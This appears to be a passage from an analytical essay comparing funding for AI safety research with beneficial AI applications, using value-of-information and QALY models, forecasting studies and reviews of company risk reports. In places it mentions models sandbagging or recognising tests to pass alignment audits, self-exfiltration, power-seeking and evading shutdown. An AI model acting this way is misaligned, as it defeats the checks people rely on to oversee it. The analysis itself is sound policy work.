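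*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers confident in a system that isn't safe. Chen and colleagues chose failures with clear tests partly to avoid this danger, but the research that matters most for preventing catastrophe may have no such tests.

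Benchmarks are much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a perfect score should change a person's mind. If a model answers 520 test prompts without one harmful response, the odds that its true rate of harm is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of almost 14. For a rate of 0.1% rather than 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by only 23%. For rates below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 harmless responses would not halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as high. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Tests that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply would need far fewer trials.

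### The reply from engineering

Nuclear engineers also have to assess reactor designs without randomised trials that compare accident rates. They measure how often pumps and valves fail, and use a model of the plant to work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. By this standard, it is unreasonable to reject AI safety benchmarks because no AI catastrophe has occurred to validate them.

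This is a good reply, but it supports using more than benchmarks alone. Reactor engineers know a great deal about how a failed valve could lead to an accident, and a valve doesn't behave differently when someone tests it. AI researchers have no comparable account of how measured failures lead to catastrophe, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, recommends borrowing from safety engineering for this reason. It found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates, and points out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

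Health economists would put the missing link into the model as an uncertain quantity. *EU Joint Clinical Assessment* notes that new kinds of treatment may never meet a strict standard for surrogates, and that agencies which use cost-effectiveness models can estimate the long-term outcome instead. For AI safety, a funder could break the share removed into four parts:

share removed = fall in the measured failure × strength of the link × part of the risk caused by that failure × chance that the grant changes what developers do

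Suppose a $100 million programme halves measured deception, deception accounts for a fifth of the risk, and there is a 10% chance that leading developers use the method and would not have found an equally good one themselves. If 20% of the measured improvement carries over to the behaviour that could cause a catastrophe, the programme removes 0.2% of the risk. With a baseline risk of 1%, the programme costs $33 per QALY. If only 2% carries over, it costs $330 per QALY. For the foundation that can buy QALYs elsewhere for $100 each, the switching value is about 7%, the carry-over at which the programme costs the same per QALY as the alternative.

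Developers could get some evidence on that figure by studying lesser harms, such as everyday deception. They could compare the test scores of successive models with how often users report being deceived, or give an improved version to randomly chosen users and count the incidents in each group. Even a strong link between test scores and everyday deception would not prove that the same training prevents a catastrophe. But if the training made no difference even to everyday deception, a figure of 7% would be hard to defend, let alone 20%.

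## What happens when both options are put into one decision model?

The small model below compares the two options directly. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to illustrate the calculation, so its results are not estimates of what either kind of grant achieves.

A funder has $100 million. If it pays for an AI application, people get the product sooner and gain 100,000 QALYs, at a cost of $1,000 per QALY. If it pays for AI safety work, it removes a small share of the risk of a catastrophe in which 8 billion people would lose 30 QALYs each, or 240 billion in total. The model ignores discounting and future generations.

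Two inputs are uncertain. The baseline risk is either 20% or 0.12%, the forecasts of two groups who disagree about AI. The grant removes either 1/100,000 or 1/1,000,000 of that risk. The funder thinks both values of each input are equally likely and treats the inputs as independent, so there are four cases, each with a 25% chance.

If the risk is 20% and the grant removes one 100,000th of it, the benefit is

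20% × (1 ÷ 100,000) × 240 billion = 480,000 QALYs

| Baseline risk | Share removed | QALYs from safety work | QALYs from the application | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 100,000 | 480,000 | 100,000 | Safety work |
| 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 48,000 | 100,000 | Application |
| 0.12% | 1 in 100,000 | 2,880 | 100,000 | Application |
| 0.12% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 288 | 100,000 | Application |

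Safety work averages 132,792 QALYs over the four cases, at about $750 per QALY. By Claxton's rule, the funder should choose it because its expected benefit is higher. But the application is better in three of the four cases, so the choice has a 75% chance of being wrong. The case in the top row accounts for 90% of the expected benefit, and even there the grant has only a 2 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

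### What the missing facts are worth

With perfect information, the funder would pay for safety work in the top row and for the application in the other three. The expected benefit would be (480,000 + 3 × 100,000) ÷ 4 = 195,000 QALYs. Subtracting the 132,792 that the funder can already expect gives an EVPI of 62,208 QALYs.

Suppose the funder could learn only the baseline risk. If it is 20%, safety work averages 264,000 QALYs and the funder still chooses it. If it is 0.12%, safety work averages 1,584 QALYs and the funder switches to the application, which provides 100,000. The expected benefit is therefore (264,000 + 100,000) ÷ 2 = 182,000 QALYs. This is 49,208 more than the 132,792 expected without the information, so learning the baseline risk is worth 49,208 QALYs.

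The same calculation gives the value of learning only the share removed. If the share is one 100,000th, safety work averages 241,440 QALYs. If it is one millionth, safety work averages 24,144, and the funder switches to the other option for 100,000. The expected benefit is (241,440 + 100,000) ÷ 2 = 170,720 QALYs, so learning the share is worth 37,928 QALYs.

The two values add up to 87,136 QALYs, well above the EVPI of 62,208. The three cases where safety work is the wrong choice show why.

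| Case | QALYs lost by choosing safety work | Would learning the risk prevent the loss? | Would learning the share prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 20%, share 1 in 1,000,000 | 52,000 | No | Yes |
| Risk 0.12%, share 1 in 100,000 | 97,120 | Yes | No |
| Risk 0.12%, share 1 in 1,000,000 | 99,712 | Yes | Yes |

When the baseline risk is low and the grant removes little of it, learning either fact is enough for the funder to choose the application. Adding the values of learning each fact counts that correction twice. The sum is too high by 24,928 QALYs, a quarter of 99,712, because this case has a 25% chance. Once the funder knows the baseline risk, also learning the share of it that the grant removes adds only 13,000 QALYs.

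Two studies can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If the application yielded 300,000 QALYs instead of 100,000, it would be the better choice on present evidence. Learning that the risk is 20% would raise the expected benefit of safety work to 264,000 QALYs, and learning that the share is one 100,000th would raise it to 241,440. Neither result would change the decision, so each study is worth nothing alone, and a funder that judged them separately would pay for neither. Together they are worth 45,000 QALYs, because safety work yields 480,000 when both results are favourable.

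If the funder is again considering the original application, but already knows that the grant removes one millionth of the risk, safety work yields 48,000 QALYs at the high risk and 288 at the low one. The application yields more QALYs in both cases, so learning the risk has no value. Two people whose estimates of the danger of AI differ by a factor of more than 150 could still agree on the grant. Safety work would yield more than the application only if the baseline risk exceeded 42%.

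If the funder instead knows that the share is 1/100,000, the switching value is about 4%, between the two forecasts, and learning the risk is worth 48,560 QALYs. A funder should therefore form some view of what its money can achieve before it pays for better forecasts of catastrophe.

At the application's price of $1,000 per QALY, the EVPI is worth $62 million. But if the research must come out of the same $100 million, the funder should pay no more than about $32 million, even for perfect information. That would leave $68 million, which would be expected to produce about 133,000 QALYs if benefits are proportional to spending. The funder could expect the same benefit from spending the full $100 million on safety work without doing the research.

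### When the two unknowns are linked

The result depends on the assumption that the risk and the share removed are independent. Suppose instead that a high risk always occurs with the small share removed, as it might if AI is hard to control, and a low risk with the larger share. Each input keeps the same two values and the same odds, but only the two middle rows of the first table remain possible. Safety work then averages 25,440 QALYs, and the application is better in both cases, so the EVPI is zero.

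A much weaker link is enough to reverse the choice. In the original model, the grant has a 50% chance of removing the larger share when the risk is 20%. If that chance falls below about 35%, with a matching rise when the risk is low, the application has the higher expected benefit.

The opposite link is also possible, because a high risk might mean that developers have neglected cheap precautions, and a grant could then remove a larger share of the risk. If the high risk always came with the larger share, safety work would average 240,144 QALYs.

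Rethink Priorities had the same problem with a model it released in 2023 to compare spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). The model drew every input independently, and the researchers warned that missing correlations "may be decisive". In their example, projects to reduce existential risk might be more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would otherwise spread quickly through space, which could make their expected value massively negative.

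Backfiring also matters in the two-option model. The application is the better option if there is more than about a 12% chance that the safety grant raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. The 2023 model included what Rethink Priorities called a "nontrivial" chance that AI projects would raise the risk. A safety method could do so by making developers confident enough to release a system they would otherwise have held back.

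### An application that changes the risk

In the model so far, the application has no effect on the chance of a catastrophe. But with 240 billion QALYs at stake, raising that chance by one in 2.4 million would cause an expected loss of 100,000 QALYs, which would cancel the application's whole benefit. Lowering it by the same amount would double the benefit.

| Effect of the application on the chance of catastrophe | Total benefit of the application, in QALYs | Better option |
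|---|---|---|
| Up by 1 in 1.2 million | −100,000 | Safety work |
| Up by 1 in 2.4 million | 0 | Safety work |
| None | 100,000 | Safety work |
| Down by 1 in 7.3 million | 133,000 | Nearly level |
| Down by 1 in 2.4 million | 200,000 | Application |
| Down by 1 in 240,000 | 1,100,000 | Application |

Some applications lower the risk by improving defences. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, gives several examples. Better information security makes it harder for people to steal a powerful model and for a model to copy itself out of its developer's control. Screening systems can stop people from ordering the genetic material for a pandemic virus. AI that monitors disease can detect an outbreak early enough to contain it. A tool such as EPIWATCH could therefore gain QALYs by detecting ordinary outbreaks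 and also reduce the chance of an engineered pandemic.

Automated safety research, such as a team of AI agents looking for ways to make models less deceptive, is another route. It is both an application of AI and a form of safety work, so it fits both of the funder's options. Forethought argues that if such agents become good at safety research before others automate the research that makes AI more capable, safety techniques might keep up with increasingly complex systems.

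The same work can also raise the risk, because an agent that can plan and run safety experiments can probably plan and run other experiments too. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that automating research in one area may help to automate it in another, and counts any harm from faster AI progress as a downside. For a tool further from AI research, such as one that helps people negotiate, Forethought expects a very small effect that could be positive or negative. Excitement about the tool might attract investment to AI, but building it also keeps engineers from working on other projects.

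Even a very small effect on when advanced AI arrives may be large enough to matter. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. An application that brought advanced AI forward by 22 minutes would then raise the risk by one in 2.4 million. Nobody can measure so small an effect, and the application might just as easily delay advanced AI by 22 minutes. But a funder that ignores the effect is assuming that it is smaller than 22 minutes.

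Dependence on AI also raises risk, but more slowly. A hospital, ministry or bank that has dismissed the staff who once did the AI's work will find it hard to switch the system off, which gives a government that sees signs of danger a stronger reason to wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this dependence would raise η, the chance that an industry cannot go back to the old technology. A funder could limit the effect by paying clinics to keep a working alternative and including that expense in the application's cost.

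If the funder doesn't know whether the application raises or lowers the risk, finding out can be worth a lot. Suppose the application is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by one in 2.4 million. Its expected benefit is still 100,000 QALYs, and safety work is still the better choice. But learning the direction of the effect would be worth 33,604 QALYs, almost as much as learning what share of the risk the safety grant removes. If the effect were ten times as large, learning its direction would be worth 483,604 QALYs, nearly eight times the EVPI of the original model.

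### Forethought's case for speeding up some applications

Forethought argues that people who want to reduce existential risk should be speeding up certain applications themselves. It describes three groups of them.

| Group | Examples | How they might reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with philosophical questions | People see dangers earlier and make fewer grave mistakes |
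| Coordination | Negotiation, checking that parties keep a treaty, monitoring that protects privacy | Companies and governments can agree not to race |
| Risk-targeted | Automated safety research, information security, detection of pathogens | Defences improve against a particular threat |

The argument depends on how much sooner a donor can bring about an application. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important one forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable products soon after they become possible. A donor may speed up the most profitable or fashionable products by only weeks or a few months, but might gain many months or even years on products that have few paying customers or face obstacles that the market is slow to remove.

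Forethought thinks that small gains could matter a great deal while AI is improving quickly, because they could change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose people become able to design a pandemic virus with AI three months before an effective screening system is ready. Suppose also that each unprotected month carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe on the model's scale, and that screening removes it. Having the system two months sooner is then worth

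2 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 240 billion = 480,000 QALYs

Having the screening system ready six months sooner gains only 720,000 QALYs, because the gap between the threat's arrival and the system being ready is three months long. If the system would have been ready before the threat anyway, the speed-up does nothing for this risk. Each month gained on a clinical tool is worth about the same as the next, but the value of a month gained on a defence depends on whether it falls inside the gap. To estimate that value, a funder has to forecast both when the threat will arrive and when the defence would be ready.

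Forethought suggests several ways to gain the time. A donor can pay for specialised training data, such as records of past errors for a tool that helps people avoid bad decisions. Donors can also pay for benchmarks that developers will try to beat, or for software that helps an existing model do a particular job. They can persuade companies to devote computing power to an application, make the product easier to use, or prepare institutions to adopt it. Donors can do most of this without anyone else's agreement, unlike a pause in AI development.

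On this basis, Forethought thinks that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should have made such applications a focus in 2025. It could imagine the right share rising above half once the applications become important. Both figures are judgements rather than calculations. The case for a large shift is that AI will do a growing share of all useful work, so people may achieve more by directing that work than by doing it themselves.

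Someone could accept most of the argument and still prefer a much lower figure. Politicians want forecasts and companies want help with negotiations, so commercial developers have good reason to build tools for both. Automated safety research has fewer customers, and specialists in existential risk know more about it than commercial developers do. That would leave the specialists with a narrower task, mostly supplying data and judging the results. Forethought replies that the market may eventually provide a tool but do so too late. This is reasonable, but it has to be argued separately for each application, with some evidence about when the tool is needed and when the market would provide it.

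Forethought's appendices discuss several other objections. Market investment may cancel a donor's early lead, leaving the application where it would have been anyway. Later AI may reproduce the donor's work almost for free, or new systems may make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought recommends choosing applications that the market neglects, aiming for near-term gains, and preferring lasting investments, such as good datasets, over software written for one model. These precautions are sensible, but they reduce the number of projects worth funding.

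The tools could do harm directly. Forethought warns that better coordination might help a small group take and keep power. Tools that let people make binding commitments could make threats more credible, or commit humanity to a choice before people understand the consequences. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues also warn that an automated safety researcher might make errors that nobody detects.

Forethought prefers speeding up safe applications to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because it provokes less opposition and one organisation can do it alone. But acting alone also carries a risk. If ten funders consider an application and one of them underestimates its danger, that funder may build it even though the other nine were right to refuse. Funders could get some protection by publishing their estimates of the danger for criticism before paying, as NICE does with its draft scopes.

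Applications outside the three groups might also reduce the risk. Forethought gives the example of better harvests, which could make war less likely and so lower the chance of a worse disaster. In the two-option model, a crop-forecasting programme worth 100,000 QALYs would match safety work if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one in 7.3 million. This possible reduction is a weak reason to fund the programme, because a donor could make a similar argument for almost any useful project, and could argue just as plausibly that the project would raise the risk.

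### Models that compare causes

Rethink Priorities has built the closest published equivalent to the two-option model. Its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, pools donations and divides them among charitable funds for global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. One of these funds, Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, pays for AI safety work. None of them specialises in beneficial AI applications, so the closest available comparison is between AI safety and ordinary global health grants, such as those made by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

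Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* sets out the calculation. Researchers first simulate the effects of each fund, in units such as years of human life. They then define several worldviews, each with its own attitude to risk, animals and the distant future, and score every fund under each worldview. Finally, they combine the worldviews in several ways and allocate the money $2 million at a time, lowering a fund's score as it receives more. The two-option model has no diminishing returns, so it always allocates the whole $100 million to one option.

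At launch, the model cut the cost-effectiveness of everything except AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would end the world or make other charitable work pointless. Rethink Priorities reached this figure by informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies, and adding its own judgement. The same discount would reduce the application's benefit in the two-option model from 100,000 QALYs to 60,000. It would also halve the EVPI, to 32,208 QALYs, because the funder would have less to gain by switching.

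A discount of 40% is hard to justify by the risk of catastrophe alone. The average baseline risk in the two-option model is about 10%, so that risk could remove at most about a tenth of the application's expected benefit. The rest of the discount would have to come from AI making the application obsolete. The current version of Rethink Priorities' model treats extinction separately and gives each fund a multiplier for everything else that AI might change. The multiplier can be above 1, as it might be for a clinical tool that improves whenever the underlying model does.

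Rethink Priorities also found that raising the original discount to 90% barely increased the money going to AI safety. This is largely because of how the worldviews treat unlikely successes. A worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, using data from March 2026, starts with a donor who cares only about people and gives some weight to those born more than 500 years from now. The scores are in weighted years of human life.

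| Fund | Score with every outcome at full weight | Score with extreme successes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The scores in the second column give full weight to the lowest 97.5% of outcomes. Above that, the weight falls quickly, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. GiveWell's score hardly changes, but the AI fund's goes from hugely positive to hugely negative, because its grants make extinction more likely in some simulations and the rare great successes no longer outweigh them.

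AI safety receives nothing in either version of the example. When every outcome is given full weight, all of a $10 million donation goes to biosecurity, and a $100 million donation is split 60:40 between biosecurity and nuclear safety. When extreme successes are discounted, the $10 million goes to GiveWell. However, AI's low rank among the catastrophe funds is not very reliable. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in the division among these funds than in its other results, because the division depends on uncertain assumptions about each threat's share of extinction risk.

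A donor torn between the two attitudes also has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the donor gives 80% credence to discounting extreme successes and 20% to counting them in full. If it splits the money in proportion to these credences, GiveWell receives $8 million and biosecurity $2 million. If it averages the scores instead, biosecurity receives everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far more than 20,000. Discounting extreme successes would have an even larger effect in the two-option model. The safety grant has an average chance of about one in 1.8 million of preventing a catastrophe, so ignoring the best 0.1% of outcomes would reduce its value to zero.

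Such small chances can also make simulation unreliable. The 2023 model drew 150,000 samples, and Rethink Priorities found that the expected value of work on existential risk could be positive in one run and negative in the next. The estimate stabilized only after billions of samples. If an analyst simulated the outcomes of the two-option model 150,000 times, there would be a 92% chance that the safety grant never prevented a catastrophe, in which case the analyst would conclude that it was worthless. Multiplying the probabilities directly, as in the first table, avoids this error.

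Few other groups work on such comparisons. According to Rethink Priorities, only 2% of the effort effective altruists spent on setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing projects across causes. That leaves donors dependent on one team's judgement. A reader of the launch announcement worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Rethink Priorities replied that critics can inspect and dispute each published assumption, and that it would welcome rival models. It also discloses grants it has received from Longview, whose AI fund it evaluates. A health agency would normally exclude someone with that financial interest from the decision, although Longview plays no part in Rethink Priorities' assessment.

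The sums are still small. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first payout was a little over $700,000 across all the funds. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Rethink Priorities defends the cost of the modelling by the value of the information it provides, and suggests that when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on it. The arithmetic is wrong, since 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000. To repay $1 million, the model would have to improve the use of $200 million by 0.5%. That is still a small improvement if the options differ as much as Rethink Priorities believes, but at the scale of the first payout, no improvement in the allocation could plausibly cover the cost.

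Rethink Priorities doesn't yet model flow-through effects (the indirect results of a grant), though it plans to. Adding a fund for AI applications to its model therefore wouldn't settle the comparison. The model could count the patients a clinical tool helps and include the chance that AI makes the tool obsolete, but it would omit any effect the tool has on the risk of catastrophe.

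## Which evidence about AI risk would change the decision?

The funder in the two-option model would gain a lot from knowing the baseline risk exactly, but it can only buy imperfect evidence, such as forecasts, interviews with experts and tests of AI systems. Researchers have tried to work out which of this evidence is worth having. They use "value of information" in more than one sense, though, and a study can look excellent in one sense and worthless in another.

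### Valuing research without pricing lives

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), points out that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. An analyst could get almost any answer by choosing among them, so Barrett puts no price on lives and scores each option only by how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe per dollar.

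Research is then worth whatever a funder could pay for it and still reduce risk at the old price. Suppose the best option on present evidence costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by two in a million. That is $50 million for each one in a million. Research then reveals an option that costs the same and lowers the chance by three in a million. At the old price this reduction would have cost $150 million, so the research was worth up to $50 million. Barrett's general formula is

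value of information = E[ c₀ × (r₁ ÷ r₀) − c₁ ]

Here c₀ and r₀ are the cost and risk reduction of the option that looks best before the research, and c₁ and r₁ are the cost and risk reduction of the best option after the research.

In Barrett's example, tracking asteroids and redirecting dangerous ones would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years. Storing a year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion, at the 70 cents a day that the poorest people spend. Each measure would remove somewhere between 10% and 90% of the risks it works against. Tracking works only against asteroids that telescopes can easily see, whereas stored food would also help people survive a dark comet's impact or a nuclear war.

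| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed per dollar by tracking | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Risk removed per dollar by food | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Best option on average | Food | Tracking |
| Chance that this option really is best | 80% | 99.9% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Barrett's inputs are rough and meant only as an illustration. The yearly chance of nuclear war in them averages about 1 in 2,700, compared with about 1 in 130,000 for a dark comet. A funder that left out nuclear war would choose tracking and be almost certain it was right. An assessment confined to AI could make the same mistake if it missed a measure that protects people against several kinds of disaster.

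The $400 million figure can be right even though tracking is almost certainly the better choice. Barrett notes that research can be worth paying for even if the best option will probably stay the same. This is consistent with the rule that information has value only if it could change a decision, because there is still a one-in-a-thousand chance that food is better. If all $400 million comes from that chance, the average gain when food is better is $400 billion, which is possible when the stockpile costs $1.8 trillion.

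Barrett's method counts only the probability of a global catastrophe, so a clinical tool that has no effect on that probability scores zero however many patients it helps. A funder could use the method to choose between two safety grants, or between a safety grant and a system for detecting engineered viruses. To compare any of these with the clinical tool, the funder needs a common unit such as the QALY.

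### What would change forecasters' minds by 2030

The forecasts of 20% and 0.12% in the two-option model come from an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

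The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued online and in video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. Still, the sceptics' median forecast rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median forecast fell only from 25% to 20%. Part of that change came from outside events, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

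The researchers also looked for "cruxes", mostly questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. The best one for bringing the camps together was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

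The most informative questions tended to be about alignment research for the concerned group, and about lethal technologies and AI systems that actually seek power for the sceptics. Progress in many AI abilities mattered little to either group. In the institute's 2022 tournament, too, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This was earlier than both groups expected, though closer to the experts' date, so it is weak evidence about which group is right about extinction.

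In a second study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They turned the responses into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much knowing the answer to each would change their own estimates. A question scoring 100% would be as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The table shows the top five questions in a smaller set that the researchers compared with popular questions from forecasting websites.

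| Event | Deadline | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Deep learning earns a specified revenue | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that is seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

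The best of the website questions scored 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. Interviewing experts therefore seems to produce better questions, but the evidence is limited to eight people's quick judgements about tiny probabilities. The process also took a lot of work.

The answer to the top question would be good evidence about extinction, but a funder that must spend its money this year can't use it. A "yes" would come only after AI had killed many people, and otherwise the answer wouldn't be known until 2050. The score accounts for how likely the event is, but not for when the answer comes or how anyone could use it.

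### A change of mind that leaves the grant unchanged

Both studies define value of information as the expected change in somebody's belief, whereas in HTA it means the expected gain from a better decision. Rosenberg and colleagues use two hypothetical forecasters to show what a fairly good question looks like, and their example can also show how far the definitions differ. Each forecaster considers a different question and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer is yes.

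| Forecaster | Risk now | Risk if the answer is yes | Risk if the answer is no | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 7.5 |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.9 |

Suppose each forecaster controls the $100 million in the two-option model and knows that the safety grant would remove one 100,000th of the risk. Safety work is then the better choice if the risk is above 4.2%. A "yes" would cut the concerned forecaster's estimate by three-quarters and more than triple the sceptic's. But whatever the answer, the concerned forecaster's estimate would stay above 4.2% and the sceptic's would stay below it. Neither would change the grant, so the answer is worth no QALYs to either of them.

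A forecaster close to the switching value could gain more from much weaker evidence. Suppose the forecaster puts the risk at 4%, and a study has a 20% chance of raising that estimate to 5% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 3.75%. The average change is only 0.4 percentage points, but the higher estimate would move the grant to safety work and gain 20,000 QALYs. The study therefore has an expected value of 4,000 QALYs, or $4 million at the application's price of $1,000 per QALY.

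A change in the application's usefulness can make the two hypothetical questions valuable, because it changes the switching value. Every row of this table uses the same forecasters and questions.

| Application's benefit, in QALYs | Risk above which safety work is better | Value of the answer to the concerned forecaster, in QALYs | Value of the answer to the sceptic, in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.5% | 0 | 1,728 |
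| 48,000 | 2% | 0 | 6,576 |
| 100,000 | 4.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 240,000 | 10% | 18,240 | 0 |
| 648,000 | 27% | 51,840 | 0 |

No row shows a benefit to both forecasters, and no added row could. The sceptic's possible estimates are all below 3.4% and the concerned forecaster's are all above 6%, so no switching value falls inside both ranges.

By the end of the study, the concerned group's forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%, while no sceptic was above 2%. With a threshold of 4.2%, at least one concerned participant would therefore have funded the application, along with all the sceptics. One sceptic thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". For a person who thinks this way, research to settle which figure is right has no decision value.

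It is reasonable for the Forecasting Research Institute to score questions by how much their answers would change belief, because it doesn't know who will use the questions, and every funder, company and government has its own switching value. A larger change in belief will cross more of these values. If they were spread evenly over the whole range, the total value of an answer would rise with the square of the change in belief, and a high score would be a sensible guide to which questions deserve study. But a funder deciding on a particular grant can do better by calculating its own switching value first.

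The definition of a catastrophe can matter as much as a crux. Ryan Greenblatt made this point in a comment on the study's forum summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024). He thought that only about a quarter of existential catastrophes from an AI takeover would meet the study's definition, because in the others many people survive without control over their future. By that ratio, a forecast of 2% under the study's definition becomes 8% under a broader one, moving from below 4.2% to above it. Whether the grant should change depends on how much people would lose in the additional cases, since some involve billions of deaths and others none.

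Both studies also focus on the size of the risk and leave out how much of it a grant can remove. The sceptic who puts the risk at 1% should fund safety work if the grant removes more than 1/24,000 of it. The concerned forecaster who puts it at 25% should fund the application if the grant removes less than 1/600,000. Some evidence can change both quantities. Suppose the concerned forecaster learns that alignment methods are failing, which raises the estimated risk to 29.7% but lowers the share the grant can remove to 1/800,000. Safety work then yields about 89,000 QALYs, less than the application, so the forecaster should move the money away from this grant even though the estimated risk is higher.

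A funder that gives equal weight to 20% and 0.12% has more to learn, because evidence about which camp is right could change its choice. It currently favours safety work, but would switch if its confidence in the 20% forecast fell from one half to about one fifth. That would take evidence nearly four times as likely to appear if the sceptics are right as if the concerned camp is right. Suppose the concerned camp gives some event an 80% chance of happening by 2030 and the sceptics give it 10%. If the event doesn't happen, confidence in the 20% forecast falls to 18% and the funder switches. Knowing whether the event will happen before making the grant would be worth about 5,700 QALYs, roughly an eighth of the value of learning the risk exactly. The institute's results suggest that events on which the two camps disagree this sharply are hard to find.

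### When a test can miss the danger

Companies that develop AI publish a different kind of evidence, assessments of the risks from their own models. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the document.

METR reviewed that part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report,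 and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing.

An earlier review by METR (2026) of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 raised a similar doubt. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because a dangerous model could pass if it recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to game the benchmark.

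In medicine, the sensitivity of a test is the share of ill patients it detects. We can use sensitivity to show how METR's doubt affects the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Suppose again that the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, and that the safety grant removes 1/100,000 of it. An audit raises an alarm only if the risk is high, but sometimes gives a clean result even then. The funder will pay for safety work unless a clean result lowers its estimate of the risk below 4.2%.

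| Sensitivity of the audit | Estimated risk after a clean result | Choice after a clean result | EVSI, in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | Safety work | 0 |
| 70% | 4.7% | Safety work | 0 |
| 80% | 3.4% | Application | 10,560 |
| 90% | 1.9% | Application | 29,560 |
| 100% | 0.12% | Application | 48,560 |

The audit has no value to this funder unless its sensitivity exceeds about 74%. Below that, a clean result is mildly reassuring but doesn't change the grant. If the funder thinks the sensitivity is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, it should use the average of 70%, and the EVSI is zero. An outside reviewer can therefore remove all of a test's decision value by casting serious doubt on it, without showing that it is a bad test.

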